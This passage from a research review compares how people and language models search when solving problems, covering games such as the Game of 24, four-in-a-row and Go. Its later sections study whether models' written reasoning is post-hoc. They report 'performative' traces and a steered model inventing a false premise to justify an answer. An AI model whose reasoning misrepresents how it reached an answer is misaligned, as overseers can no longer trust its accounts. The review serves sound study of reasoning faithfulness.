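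Gowers had also argued that if models were better than people at every aspect of mathematics, their speed would already have produced "much more of a flood of results". Two months later, 722 papers appeared in one day. This removes the evidence he gave for thinking that models were still worse than people at some aspects. It doesn't prove that they are now better at all of them, and the model still failed on most of the problems it was given.

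Gowers's explanation of how models succeed has held up better, because it never depended on counterexamples. He pointed out that mathematicians look for objects even when they are proving general theorems. To prove that no continuous deformation turns a sphere into a doughnut's surface, one looks for a property that only one of them has. Every loop on a sphere can shrink to a point, but a loop around a doughnut's hole can't. The theorem is about all deformations, but the main task is to find one suitable property. A solver who is good at trying many candidates could therefore also be good at proving theorems, so the lower share of counterexamples doesn't show that models have stopped working by trying many candidates.

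He also thought that models benefit from knowing so much mathematics, and the autumn's results support this. Goldberg calls the absorption of all past work "a key ingredient". In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes one of his favourite tricks, replacing a geometric space with an object from another field, the study of long-run behaviour in dynamical systems. The trick and two papers that use it appeared in OpenAI's solutions to two completely different problems. Sauer called the solutions "deeply creative" and said he was stunned.

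His reaction does not fit well with the idea that models stumble on standard arguments. Much of what mathematicians call insight is seeing that a known trick applies in an unexpected place, and three hours is far too short to try every combination of trick and problem. Aaronson (2026) similarly refers to "clever new ideas" in all 372 papers in *The Mathocalypse*, though he wrote this a few days after their release, before anyone could have studied them all.

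Experts are still more amazed by the results than by the methods, the mixed reaction that Gowers described in August. In October, OpenAI's model proved that the zeros in the Riemann hypothesis can't lie in a certain strip near the edge of the region where they might have been. Tim Santens told Proofs and Prompts that he had considered this result "complete science fiction". But according to Leech and colleagues, the 199-page paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible, though it also proves a new sieve (a tool for counting primes). Under the test that Gowers proposed, the method itself has to be surprising.

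It is hard to believe that the strongest models entirely lack a "nose" for promising approaches, given the length of the new proofs and the modest computation behind most of the October results. We don't yet know how theirs compares with a good mathematician's, because that depends on how many dead ends each explores. OpenAI published its prompts and a condensed summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the 372 problems.

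## How people's search and models' search compare when both are recorded

Researchers need records of both people's and models' searches to find out whether people explore fewer dead ends. Few studies have both, and the clearest evidence comes from simple games, where steps are easy to tell apart.

### People thinking aloud

Wurgaft and colleagues asked 640 people to think aloud while they played the Game of 24. Each person had three minutes for each of ten problems. Software transcribed the recordings, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned each transcript into a graph of the numbers available to the player and the operations the player tried. About a fifth of the trials contained no relevant speech. After excluding these and others, the researchers had 4,947 trials by 541 people. Claude agreed with human coders somewhat less than they agreed with each other, but it finished the coding in two hours,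 when they would have needed about 816 hours.

To see whether people searched at random, the researchers compared them with a program that made the same number of random legal moves. People's moves clustered far more than the program's, with different players tending to try the same sequences, especially those of two or three operations, so they evidently shared habits.

These habits didn't always lead towards a solution. Players tried division much less often than the other operations, but 29 of the problems couldn't be solved without it. Players solved 20% of those problems, compared with 59% of the rest. Of the players who failed on a problem that needed division, 47% never tried it.

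Players rarely worked backward from 24. They set a subgoal in only 9% of trials, and 58% of players never set one. The most common subgoal was a pair of factors of 24, such as 3 and 8. Players solved 65% of the trials in which they set one subgoal and 53% of those in which they set none, but with two or more subgoals they did no better than with none. These patterns were weaker, or not statistically significant, when other language models coded the transcripts.

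So people playing this game mostly combine numbers and see what comes out. Most don't plan backward from the goal the way the parent in Newell and Simon's nursery school example does. However, the participants were ordinary adults recruited online, whereas Gowers was comparing models with good mathematicians.

Players tried more operations of every kind in failed trials than in successful ones, partly because a trial ended as soon as the player found a solution and otherwise ran for the full three minutes. The difference therefore doesn't show that exploring widely caused the failures.

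Talking might itself change how people solve problems, so another 60 people played without being asked to speak. They solved 53% of their problems, and people who thought aloud solved 49% of the same ones, a difference just short of statistical significance. Thinking aloud also made people slightly slower, at 125 seconds per problem against 118. The same problems were hard in both groups, so there is no sign that talking changed people's methods. This comparison can't show whether the people who thought aloud said everything they thought.

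### Solutions that arrive without warning

People sometimes solve a problem with hardly anything to report beforehand. In 1987, the psychologists Janet Metcalfe and David Wiebe had people rate at regular intervals how close they felt to solving a problem. The ratings rose gradually on algebra problems but stayed fairly flat on insight problems until the answer suddenly appeared. In a typical insight problem, water lilies double in area every day and cover a lake on day 60, and people have to work out when they covered half of it. People often start calculating, and then see that it must have been day 59.

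Metcalfe and Wiebe's participants had something like the "nose" that Gowers describes on algebra problems, but not on insight problems. An expert may have a better sense of progress in her own field, but people don't always know when they are close to a solution.

The ratings can't show whether people were searching before the answer came. They may have tried many ideas unconsciously, as Poincaré supposed, or the right idea may have been the first to occur to them. Either way, a recording would contain silence or some unrelated calculation, then the answer. A graph drawn from it would make the person appear to have barely searched.

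### Models at the same game

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReJump*, drew similar graphs for language models playing the Game of 24. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro read each trace, build a tree of the partial solutions in it, and label each move through the tree as a calculation, a check or a return to an earlier point. They studied five reasoning models from 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

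They also compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models solved more puzzles, but about the same share of their attempts succeeded. They did better because they made more attempts, and more varied ones, within each trace, which is close to what Gowers described.

The finding by Zeng and colleagues also qualifies the finding by Yue and colleagues that reinforcement learning narrows a model's search. Yue and colleagues compared separate answers to the same question, whereas Zeng and colleagues counted attempts within one answer. Both findings can be true, since training could make a model's answers more alike while increasing the trial and error within each answer.

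Exploring widely helped the models. For each puzzle, the researchers took three answers from the same model and picked the one whose successive attempts were furthest apart in the tree. With this method, Alibaba's QwQ-32B reached 82% accuracy, compared with 76% for a majority vote among the three answers. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus reached 84%, compared with 77% for the majority vote.

All five models also wasted effort. They often kept searching after finding a correct solution, or retried combinations they had already worked through. They didn't all search the same way. DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3 Mini were about equally accurate, but DeepSeek-R1 tried more possibilities and a smaller share of them worked.

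In *A Fragile Number Sense*, Rahman and Mishra (2025) gave three reasoning models 25 fairly hard games in June 2025 and told them not to use code. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 65%, DeepSeek-R1 32% and OpenAI's o3 22%. Their most common mistake was declaring a game unsolvable. Rahman and Mishra concluded that models lack the "number sense" that lets people search efficiently, but they tested no people, so the comparison relies on an assumption about what people can do. The participants who thought aloud solved only about half of their problems, though on different problems. The models' scores are also a year and a half old.

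### Looking ahead in four-in-a-row

*Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of search. It uses four-in-a-row, a game in which two players take turns putting a piece on any empty square of a 4-by-9 board until one wins by getting four in a line. The game is useful because psychologists had already studied how people plan in it, and models are less likely to have memorised it than chess.

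In the study, 27 language models played one another. For 13 of them, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, outsiders can see only a summary of the reasoning. The analysis therefore covers the 9,696 full traces from the other 14, which are mostly models with downloadable weights, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking.

GPT-5 turned each trace into a search tree by listing every move that the trace explicitly considered. If a model considers playing on square A, imagines its opponent replying on B or C, and also considers D without looking any further, the tree has two first moves, A and D, with B and C below A. A person did the same by hand for 140 traces. GPT-5's tree matched the person's in three quarters of them, and the rest usually differed by only one move. GPT-5 didn't systematically leave out the deeper moves.

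The longest line in a tree averaged 1.78 moves, counting both players' moves, so a typical trace contained the model's own move and often a reply, but seldom much more. The model that looked furthest ahead averaged 3.48 moves. In 2023, Bas van Opheusden and colleagues estimated that people look 4 to 6 moves ahead, with experienced players looking further than beginners.

The models' search was far from brute force. The 140 traces checked by a person contained 800 first moves and 350 later ones, an average of fewer than six first moves and two or three later moves per turn. An empty board allows 36 first moves and 1,260 combinations of a first move and a reply. Since the models left out nearly all of the tree, the question is whether they left out the right parts.

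Models that considered more first moves won more games. Once the researchers took this into account, looking further ahead made no measurable difference. This is weak evidence about depth, because there were only 14 models and those that searched widely also tended to search deeply. There is better evidence that searching more helps. GPT-OSS-120B played at two levels of reasoning effort, and at the higher level it built larger trees and won more often with the same network.

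### Whether models use what they see ahead

A model may write out a long line of play and then choose a move without using it. To test for this, Chen and colleagues compared two rules for predicting a model's move from its search tree.

Both rules use a score for each position, *h*(*s*). It counts each player's unblocked pairs, threes and fours, and adds some credit for pieces near the centre. The researchers fitted the score's weights to each model's moves.

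The *myopic rule* predicts the first move that leads immediately to the highest-scoring position. The *full-tree rule* works backward from the scores at the ends of the branches, assuming that each player picks the continuation that is best for them. Suppose move A leads to a position scored 5, but the trace includes a reply that lowers it to 1. Move B leads to a position scored 3, and the best reply lowers it to 2. The myopic rule predicts A, while the full-tree rule predicts B because 2 is better than 1.

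A third rule combines the two. For a position *s* that has further moves below it in the tree, its value is

*V*(*s*) = (1 − γ) × *h*(*s*) + γ × (the best value among the next positions, for whoever is to move).

This is the full-tree rule when γ is 1 and the myopic rule when γ is 0. The best-fitting value of γ was close to 0 for every model.

The myopic rule also predicted moves better than the full-tree rule for all 13 models that produced enough usable trees. On turns where only one rule predicted the move correctly, it was the myopic rule 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times. The models therefore mostly chose as if they had not explored the deeper branches. For people, however, van Opheusden and colleagues found that tree search predicted moves better than a myopic rule.

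The models are less careless than "myopic" suggests, because the score includes the opponent's threats. A move that leaves the opponent with three in a row gets a low score even if the search doesn't reach the opponent's reply. The models that gave the most weight to their opponent's threats also won the most.

Good predictions still don't show what causes a model's choice, so the researchers deleted certain paragraphs from the traces of three models, gave each model its shortened trace and let it choose again. The table shows how often the models then chose a different move.

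| What the researchers deleted | Share of turns on which the move changed |
|---|---|
| The final decision | 0–2% |
| The final decision and everything about the chosen move | 32–60% |
| The final decision and everything about the most discussed rejected move | 0–1% |
| The final decision and the deeper lookahead about the chosen move | 3–5% |

The trace clearly affects the model's choice, since deleting the discussion of the chosen move often led the model to pick a different one. But the deeper lookahead had little effect. When the researchers restored only the paragraphs about the move and its immediate consequences, the model nearly always chose its original move. Restoring the deeper paragraphs as well lowered the share of changed moves by at most another two percentage points.

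This result calls for caution because a paragraph that mentions only the candidate move may also contain a verdict, such as "this looks strong", that the model reached by looking several moves ahead. Once that paragraph is back in the trace, the model no longer needs the lookahead that produced the verdict. A person who has worked out that a move is good could likewise forget the details and still play it. The better fit of the myopic rule is harder to explain this way, although that rule depends on the researchers' choice of score.

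Chen and colleagues suggest several reasons why models might not use their lookahead. A model may be unable to carry values back up a search tree spread over a long text. It may have learned to respond to obvious threats instead. Ignoring the lookahead may also be the better choice if the model often gets the imagined positions wrong. Looking ahead is tiring and takes time, so people have a reason to stop when it doesn't help them. A model under no such pressure can keep writing out lines of play it doesn't use.

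### How far the two kinds of tree are comparable

Van Opheusden and colleagues couldn't see what their players imagined, so they fitted a search program to the players' moves and estimated how far ahead the program had to look to match them. The figure of 4 to 6 moves is therefore inferred from behaviour, while 1.78 is a count of moves that models wrote down. That count would miss any further moves a model considered inside its forward passes, but the human estimate would include moves a person considered silently. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the trees came from different procedures.

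The size of the difference in depth therefore means little. The contrast between the rules is more informative, because researchers in both studies tested whether lookahead helped predict players' moves. It did for people but not for models, though the lookahead came from the program in the human study and from the traces in the model study.

The comparison also depends on how experienced the people are. Chen and colleagues cite 2026 work by Katherine Collins and others, which found that people who encounter a game for the first time simulate it quickly and without looking far ahead. These models resemble beginners in how they choose. The four-in-a-row results therefore partly support the view that people and models search alike if the people are novices, but count against it if they are experienced players.

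### The same problems, written and spoken

Board games leave out most of what people reason about. Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*. They listed 28 elements of reasoning from cognitive science, such as checking a step, working backward, and noticing the limits of one's own knowledge. They then used GPT-4.1 to look for each element in about 192,000 traces from 18 sources, nearly all of them language models, and in 1,346 recordings of people thinking aloud.

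The direct comparison is much smaller than readers might expect from the headline number. It covers 30 problems, which people solved aloud and 15 models solved in writing. Each model produced one trace per problem. Ten of the problems were story problems with a definite answer, ten asked for a diagnosis and a remedy, and ten were open-ended cases.

Every element that people used also appeared in the models' traces. After adjusting for length, 25 of the 28 elements were more common in the models. The exceptions included awareness of one's situation and of one's own abilities, both more common in people. One problem described a close friend who is warm in person but takes a day or two to answer messages. A participant said that prompt replies mattered to them personally, and that they might have to think about whether the friendship met their needs. The model Olmo 3 reached the same diagnosis,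 a mismatch in communication styles, but went through the situation point by point as an outsider would.

Part of the difference comes from how the reasoning is recorded. People thinking aloud leave out steps that are automatic for them, and models write much more, so it would be wrong to conclude that people do less of nearly everything.

The two groups differed most in their failed attempts. The table gives average scores for three of the elements, adjusted for length. A higher score means the element was more clearly present.

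| Element | People, correct answer | People, incorrect answer | Models, correct answer | Models, incorrect answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical coherence | 1.81 | 1.02 | 1.94 | 1.76 |
| Checking individual steps | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Judging overall progress | 0.69 | 0.56 | 1.06 | 0.46 |

When people got a problem wrong, their reasoning was usually much less coherent, and more of it was about themselves, such as remarks that they weren't good at this type of problem. A model's incorrect traces were nearly as coherent as its correct ones, and the clearest sign of an error was that the model checked its work much less. Judging reasoning by its coherence therefore works fairly well on people but could miss most of a model's failures.

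This finding depends on how the answers were graded. GPT-4.1 did the grading, and for problems without a definite answer, it compared each response with one by Claude Sonnet 4.5. On those problems, a human answer marked "incorrect" may only be one that Claude would not have given. A transcript of hesitant speech may also seem incoherent to a grader even when the thinking is sound.

As the problems became more open-ended, people talked more about their goals and their own limits, while models talked about them less. Models also checked their work much less, while people checked about as much as before. Li and colleagues connect the drop in models' checking with reinforcement learning on verifiable answers, which rewards checking where there is something definite to check. This seems plausible, but they didn't test it by comparing models with and without such training.

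On problems that called for a diagnosis, successful reasoners usually began by picking out the relevant facts and constraints. People most often began this way on both diagnosis problems and open-ended cases. Models most often started building a solution straight away, and did so in 45% of their diagnosis traces. On story problems, successful reasoners in both groups also started by building a solution, so the difference matters mainly when the reasoner first has to work out what the problem is.

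Models can begin by describing the problem when told to. Li and colleagues turned the order of steps in successful traces into instructions and put them before new problems. On open-ended problems, this raised the accuracy of the five strongest models tested by an average of 9.7 percentage points. These models evidently had the abilities they needed but didn't use them in the best order unprompted. The weakest models did worse on all types of problem, apparently because following the plan was too demanding for them.

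### What a failing search looks like

Long traces that fail have a recognisable pattern. *The Shape of Overthinking* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) analysed 6,000 traces in which Qwen3-8B, a small open model, attempted 60 problems from the AIME mathematics competition. The same model then scored each line for how strongly it reconsidered something earlier. The researchers counted reversals within 500 words of each other as a *burst*.

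Nearly all traces contained some backtracking, and it often came earlier in the correct ones. On the 2024 problems, the first moderate reversal typically came after about 2,000 words in correct traces and 3,000 in incorrect ones. But correct traces backtracked less after that, averaging fewer than two bursts, while incorrect traces averaged nearly five. In the last twentieth of a trace, reversals made up 4–5% of the lines in correct traces and 21–25% in incorrect ones.

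Some of this is expected, because a model that has found the answer has little left to reconsider, and incorrect traces come more often from hard problems. The pattern is still informative because it also appeared in 11 other combinations of models and subjects, and because the failed trials in the Game of 24 look rather similar, with people who hadn't found a solution also trying further operations. Early changes of mind are normal in a successful search, and both models and people keep searching when they are stuck.

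*The Illusion of Thinking*, an earlier and better-known study, described failure differently. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) gave models four puzzles that they could make harder step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, where moving a stack of *n* disks from one peg to another takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves. Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on easy versions. Reasoning models did better on medium versions, and the accuracy of both fell to zero on hard ones.

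Near the point of collapse, the reasoning models also began to write less, although they were well below their length limit. When they failed, they often settled on a wrong answer early and kept it. This is nearly the opposite of the late reversals in the AIME traces, which suggests that models fail in different ways on different tasks.

The models tested were from early 2025, chiefly Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, and Bubeck considers the results out of date. The long proofs of autumn 2026 also make it hard to believe that models are generally unable to sustain long reasoning, though they don't show how the newer models would do on these puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues tested no people, so the models' collapse is not evidence that people search better. A Tower of Hanoi with ten disks takes at least 1,023 moves, and few people would write all of them down without a mistake.

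### Between blind search and an expert program

*TsuGO* (Bai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested a somewhat newer set of models on problems from the board game Go in which the player must find the move that saves or captures a group of stones. In one version the model chose from four moves, and in the other it had to come up with the move itself.

The study compared the models with two programs that could each examine 200 lines of play per problem. One searches without any learned knowledge of Go, and the other, KataGo, uses a trained neural network to guide its search. The table shows the percentage of problems on which each found the right first move.

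| Solver | Easy, four choices | Easy, open board | Hard, open board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search without learned guidance | 33 | 5 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 52 | 28 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80 | 65 | 19 |
| KataGo | 97 | 49 | 43 |

Models did much better than the unguided program on the easy open problems, so they weren't searching blindly. On hard problems, most models did badly. The stronger models considered the right move earlier and stayed with it longer, while the weaker ones spread their effort over superficial checks of wrong moves. Bai and colleagues' conclusion that models lag far behind KataGo is true on the hard problems, but on easy problems without a list of choices, Gemini 3.1 Pro beat KataGo by 16 percentage points.

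Go players have ranked these problems by difficulty, but no people took part in the study. It places models between a poor searcher and a good one, but doesn't show where an ordinary player would fall.

### Whether this applies to the strongest models

The studies cover mostly small or older models, and only one of them recorded people and models on the same problems.

| Study | Record of people | Models whose reasoning the researchers read |
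|---|---|---|
| Wurgaft and colleagues | 541 people thinking aloud | None |
| Zeng and colleagues | None | Mainly five reasoning models from 2025 |
| Chen and colleagues | Earlier estimates, inferred from people's moves | 14 models, mostly open, such as DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2 Thinking |
| Li and colleagues | 1,346 recordings on 30 problems | Mostly open models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters |
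| Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi | None | Mainly Qwen3-8B |
| Shojaee and colleagues | None | Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek models |
| Bai and colleagues | None | Open models such as Kimi K2.5, and summaries from Gemini models |

These results don't show how the strongest models of late 2026 search, because their developers don't release the raw traces. Summaries are a poor substitute because they may leave out the dead ends that researchers want to count. For example, the Go results for Gemini 3.1 Pro show how accurate the model is, but the measurements of its search describe only the summaries.

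The myopia in four-in-a-row may not carry over to tasks like long proofs. A player can ignore a line of play it has explored and still make a legal move, often a good one, but a model that ignored its earlier results in a long proof would usually fail. The edited record of the unit distance proof also shows a model building on its earlier attempts. Models may therefore use their earlier steps much better when the task requires it.

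Researchers could estimate how far ahead the strongest models look in four-in-a-row without seeing their traces. Van Opheusden and colleagues estimated this for people from their moves alone, and Chen and colleagues have published the logs of all their games, including those of the 13 models with hidden reasoning. Applying van Opheusden's method to those games would measure people and models in the same way, and it would also count any lookahead that a model does without writing it down.

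## Whether the answer is fixed before the reasoning is written

According to the rationalisation claim, a model already has its answer when it starts to write its reasoning. This is unlikely for problems that need many steps in sequence, because a single forward pass can only do a limited number, but plenty of questions need few steps or none. Researchers have tested the claim by cutting reasoning traces short, predicting the answer from the model's activations before it is written, and altering the activations to see whether the answer changes.

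### Cutting the trace short

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues had a 175-billion-parameter language model write out its reasoning on multiple-choice questions. They then had it answer each question again with none of that reasoning, with only the first sentence, with the first two, and so on. If the model gives the same answer with none of the reasoning as with all of it, the reasoning probably didn't produce the answer.

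In one question, 30% of an invented people, the Huhulians, own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model had to say what percentage of all Huhulians have at least four televisions. It multiplied 0.24 by 0.3 and chose 7.2%. If the trace stops before the multiplication, the model has to multiply in its activations or guess.

The trace changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra problems. In the table, the score for early answers is roughly the share that differed from the final answer, averaged over every point where the researchers cut the trace. It would be 0 if the model always gave its final answer from the start.

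| Task | Early answers that differed | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems | 0.44 | 28% | 43% |
| Logic questions from a civil service exam | 0.26 | 42% | 43% |
| Exam questions from 57 subjects | 0.12 | 68% | 71% |
| Choosing how a text continues | 0.12 | 71% | 66% |
| Easy school science | 0.02 | 96% | 96% |

On the logic questions, the trace often changed the answer but raised accuracy by only one percentage point, so it must have changed nearly as many answers from right to wrong as from wrong to right. A trace can therefore determine the answer without making it much more likely to be correct.

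These traces averaged only four sentences, and the model predates reasoning models. The test also forces the model to answer at an unusual moment, so it shows what the model can answer then, which isn't necessarily what it would have settled on.

### Reading the answer from the activations

A probe avoids this problem because it doesn't interrupt the model. Cox and colleagues used probes on five small models (1.5 to 9 billion parameters) and four kinds of yes-or-no question. They recorded each model's activations at the last token before the trace, the colon in "Let's think step by step:".

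Their probe is simple. Let **μ**_yes be the average of these activations over the training questions to which the model eventually answered yes, and **μ**_no the average over those to which it answered no. The difference,

**w** = **μ**_yes − **μ**_no,

is a direction in the space of activations. The more closely the activations on a new question point along **w**, the more strongly the probe predicts a yes. The researchers scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random "yes" question above a random "no" question. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

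| Question | Probe scores for the five models | Accuracy of Gemma 2 9B without and with a trace |
|---|---|---|
| Does this statement contain an anachronism? | 0.99–1.00 | 87.4%, 87.8% |
| Is this behaviour acceptable? | 0.99–1.00 | 89.8%, 88.6% |
| Is this sentence about sport plausible? | 0.81–0.96 | 77.8%, 89.0% |
| Does this conclusion follow from the premises? | 0.69–0.88 | 65.4%, 89.6% |

The probes predicted the answer almost perfectly on tasks where the trace made little difference to accuracy, and did worst on logical deduction, where the trace helped most. So the models seem to have had the answer early when they could answer without reasoning, and to have worked out much of it in the trace when they couldn't.

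### Pushing the model towards the other answer

A probe might detect something that accompanies the answer but doesn't influence it. To test this, Cox and colleagues replaced the activations **x** at every token the model wrote with **x** + α**w**. A positive α pushes the model towards yes and a negative one towards no. As a control, they added vectors of the same size in random directions at right angles to **w**.

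Pushing along **w** changed more answers than the control did. The difference was clearest in the two largest models, where random pushes had less effect. In one example, a model had correctly judged a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi implausible. When the researchers pushed it towards yes, it wrote that Messi was a basketball player and concluded that the sentence was plausible.

The invented premise looks like a reason made up for an answer the model already had. But the push may instead have put the false premise in the trace, and the premise may then have led to the answer. Cox and colleagues reply that in other cases the answer changed even though the trace stayed true. This is a good reply, but the push continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it may have changed the answer directly.

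The method also barely worked on the one reasoning model they tried. The probe predicted that model's answers to some extent, but pushing along **w** seldom changed them.

### Recall questions and hard ones

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. They used exam questions that mostly require recall and graduate-level science questions that take several steps. At each point in a trace, they predicted the final answer with a probe and by forcing the model to answer. They also asked another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which answer, if any, the text so far had reached.

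On the recall questions, the probe was usually right from the start, long before the reader could tell. In one trace, DeepSeek-R1 was asked what "New World Order" meant. The probe's confidence in the final answer was over 90% at the first step. The model still began by writing that it needed to recall the term, and it went through all four options three times. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning "performative".

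They summarised the difference between the probe and the reader in one number:

| Model | Recall questions | Hard science questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

This number compares how fast the two accuracies rise over the course of the trace. Suppose the probe's accuracy rises from 85% to 95% while the reader's rises from 25% to 95%. The rises are 0.10 and 0.70, which gives a gap of 0.60. If both rise by the same amount, the gap is 0, even if the probe is more accurate throughout. DeepSeek-R1's gap of 0.012 on hard questions therefore means that its answer became readable in the text about as quickly as in its activations. It doesn't mean that the probe and the reader were equally accurate.

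The contrast between easy and hard questions is much larger for DeepSeek-R1 than for GPT-OSS. For GPT-OSS, the gap on hard science questions was still about half the gap on recall questions.

The probe could predict larger models' answers earlier in the trace. On recall questions, it was accurate almost immediately for the full DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters). For the smallest related model (1.5 billion), its accuracy started near chance and improved mainly in the second half of the trace, probably because larger models store more of the facts. Lanham and colleagues also found that larger models relied less on their traces on most tasks.

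Boppana and colleagues then looked at changes of course in the trace, such as backtracking or announcing a sudden realisation. These occurred at a rate of 0.020 per step when the probe's confidence was high from beginning to end, and 0.045 in other traces, which suggests that many of them reflect real uncertainty. On a question about Python, DeepSeek-R1 first favoured an answer that is correct for an older version. After the trace mentioned the version number, both the text and the probe's prediction switched.

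A difference of little more than a factor of two doesn't support the claim in the paper's abstract that such changes of course occur "almost exclusively" alongside large shifts in belief. When the researchers looked for changes in the text and in the probe within ten steps of each other, they found no consistent pattern across models and question sets.

### Where a long trace settles

A model may reach its answer well before its reasoning ends, even if it didn't have that answer at the start. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) forced three reasoning models to answer after each sentence of their traces. They kept only problems on which the trace had clearly helped, so the results don't cover questions the models could answer immediately.

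The models' confidence usually jumped instead of growing steadily. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the next largest. On average, it came 43–68% of the way through the trace, depending on the problem set. In a Gemma model from Google, it came only 13–23% of the way through. Before the jump, the models often assigned some confidence to one or more other answers and then dropped them, as one would expect if they were still working the problem out.

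To see which part of the trace affected the answer, the researchers altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on competition mathematics. When they altered a fifth of the numbers before the jump, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they altered a fifth of the numbers after it. The comparison is a little unfair, because in the first case they also removed the rest of the trace, where the model might have caught the errors. Still, the answer evidently depended mostly on the part before the jump.

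*Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) reports a similar split in five reasoning models, which wrote 41–52% of their tokens after first reaching their final answer. Much of a long trace can therefore be post-hoc even when the earlier reasoning produced the answer.

### Steps with little effect

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, measured the effect of individual steps. This is the study behind the figure of 30–60% that Quanta Magazine cites. They slightly altered the numbers in a step, made the model answer immediately after it, and recorded how much the probability of the final answer changed. They did this once with the earlier steps intact, giving a change *N*, and once with the earlier steps altered too, giving a change *S*. The step's score is

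½ (|*N*| + |*S*|).

*N* shows whether the answer depends on the step, and *S* shows whether the step can lead to the answer without much help from the others. Suppose a step checks a result. With the earlier steps intact, altering the check lowers the probability of the answer from 0.95 to 0.94, so *N* is 0.01. With the earlier steps altered, the correct check raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.50, so *S* is 0.40. The score is about 0.2. The answer barely depended on the check, but the model could have used it to recover from a mistake.

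On a standard set of mathematics problems, the share of steps that scored 0.005 or less ranged from nearly 30% in Nemotron3-Super-120B to nearly 60% in Qwen3.6-35B. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps from Nemotron's traces largely preserved its accuracy, while removing high-scoring steps quickly lowered it. Low-scoring and high-scoring steps were mixed throughout the traces.

A useful step can still get a low score. The model has to answer immediately after the step, so an early result that only becomes useful twenty steps later may score close to zero. This may be why later steps scored higher on average, even though Scalena and colleagues found that the last part of a trace hardly matters.

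Repetition causes a similar problem. If a trace states twice that the hypotenuse is 13, deleting either statement alone won't change the answer, but deleting both might. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) reports that more than 90% of steps could be deleted one at a time without changing the answer that a judge model took from the trace. This shows how repetitive the traces were, but it doesn't mean the model could have done without all those steps at once.

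### Recall, search and planning before the trace

If a model settles on the answer to a recall question before writing its reasoning, the answer probably comes from memory. But a model could also search inside its activations and write the reasoning afterwards, which would make both the search claim and the rationalisation claim true.

Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, observed something like this in a model built to reason without writing. The model, Huginn, has 3.5 billion parameters and can pass its activations through the same four layers many times before it produces a token. The number of passes varied during training, so researchers can read its answer after any pass. Cui and Ye gave it 260 multiple-choice questions and tracked its answers over 30 passes.

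When asked what starfish are classified as, Huginn first gave all four options similar probabilities, then favoured "fish", then switched to the correct answer, "echinoderm". In 32% of cases, it favoured one answer for at least three rounds before moving to another. The answer it switched from was usually the wrong option closest in meaning to the question. Of these switches, 52% ended at the correct answer. Huginn also took longer to settle on an answer when the wrong options were plausible.

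So a network can switch from one candidate answer to another without writing anything. But Huginn had only four options to choose from, which is a very small search. An ordinary language model also runs each layer only once per token, so it has less opportunity to switch answers before it starts writing. The study doesn't show that ordinary models search in this way.

There is better evidence that ordinary models plan what they will write. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses a rhyme before writing the line that ends with it. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports similar planning in 23 open models. Models also plan in ordinary answers, where a model writes "an" because it is going to write "elephant".

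Other studies found such rhyme planning mainly in larger models. According to *Where's the Plan?* (2026), information about the coming rhyme is present at the line break in the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models tested, but not clearly in the smaller ones. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found that larger Qwen3 models choose the rhyme in advance, but found no sign that they build the rest of the line toward it.

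A model that can choose a word in advance, such as a rhyme, and write towards it has an ability that rationalisation requires. It may not use that ability when it reasons, and it may choose the rhyme without a search.

### Training on reasoning written for a known answer

Some training methods directly teach models to write reasoning for answers they have been shown. An early example is STaR, which Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2022. A model attempts a set of problems and keeps the reasoning that led to correct answers. When it fails, it gets the correct answer as a hint and writes reasoning that leads there, a step Zelikman and colleagues called "rationalization". The model then trains on both kinds of reasoning as if it had never seen the hints.

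The method is useful because correct answers are far easier to collect than good reasoning. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied its main drawback in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*. The model that writes the training examples can see the answer, but the model that learns from them will have to reason without it. They argue that the second model learns a direct, confident style with little exploration, which fails when the model doesn't already know the answer.

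One of their measures is how much the visible answer guides each word. Let *H* be the model's uncertainty about the next token. The measure is the average over the trace of

*H*(next token | question, trace so far) − *H*(next token | question, answer, trace so far).

A large value means that seeing the answer made the next word much easier to predict.

Telling the model not to reveal the answer until the end reduced the number of words that the trace shared with the answer, but made the writing depend on the answer more. Peng and colleagues compare this to a person told not to think of something, who has to keep it in mind to avoid it. It worked better to have the model first outline the kinds of steps needed, such as planning or inference, without specific values. Models trained on the resulting traces scored up to 10 points higher than those trained on traces that hid the answer.

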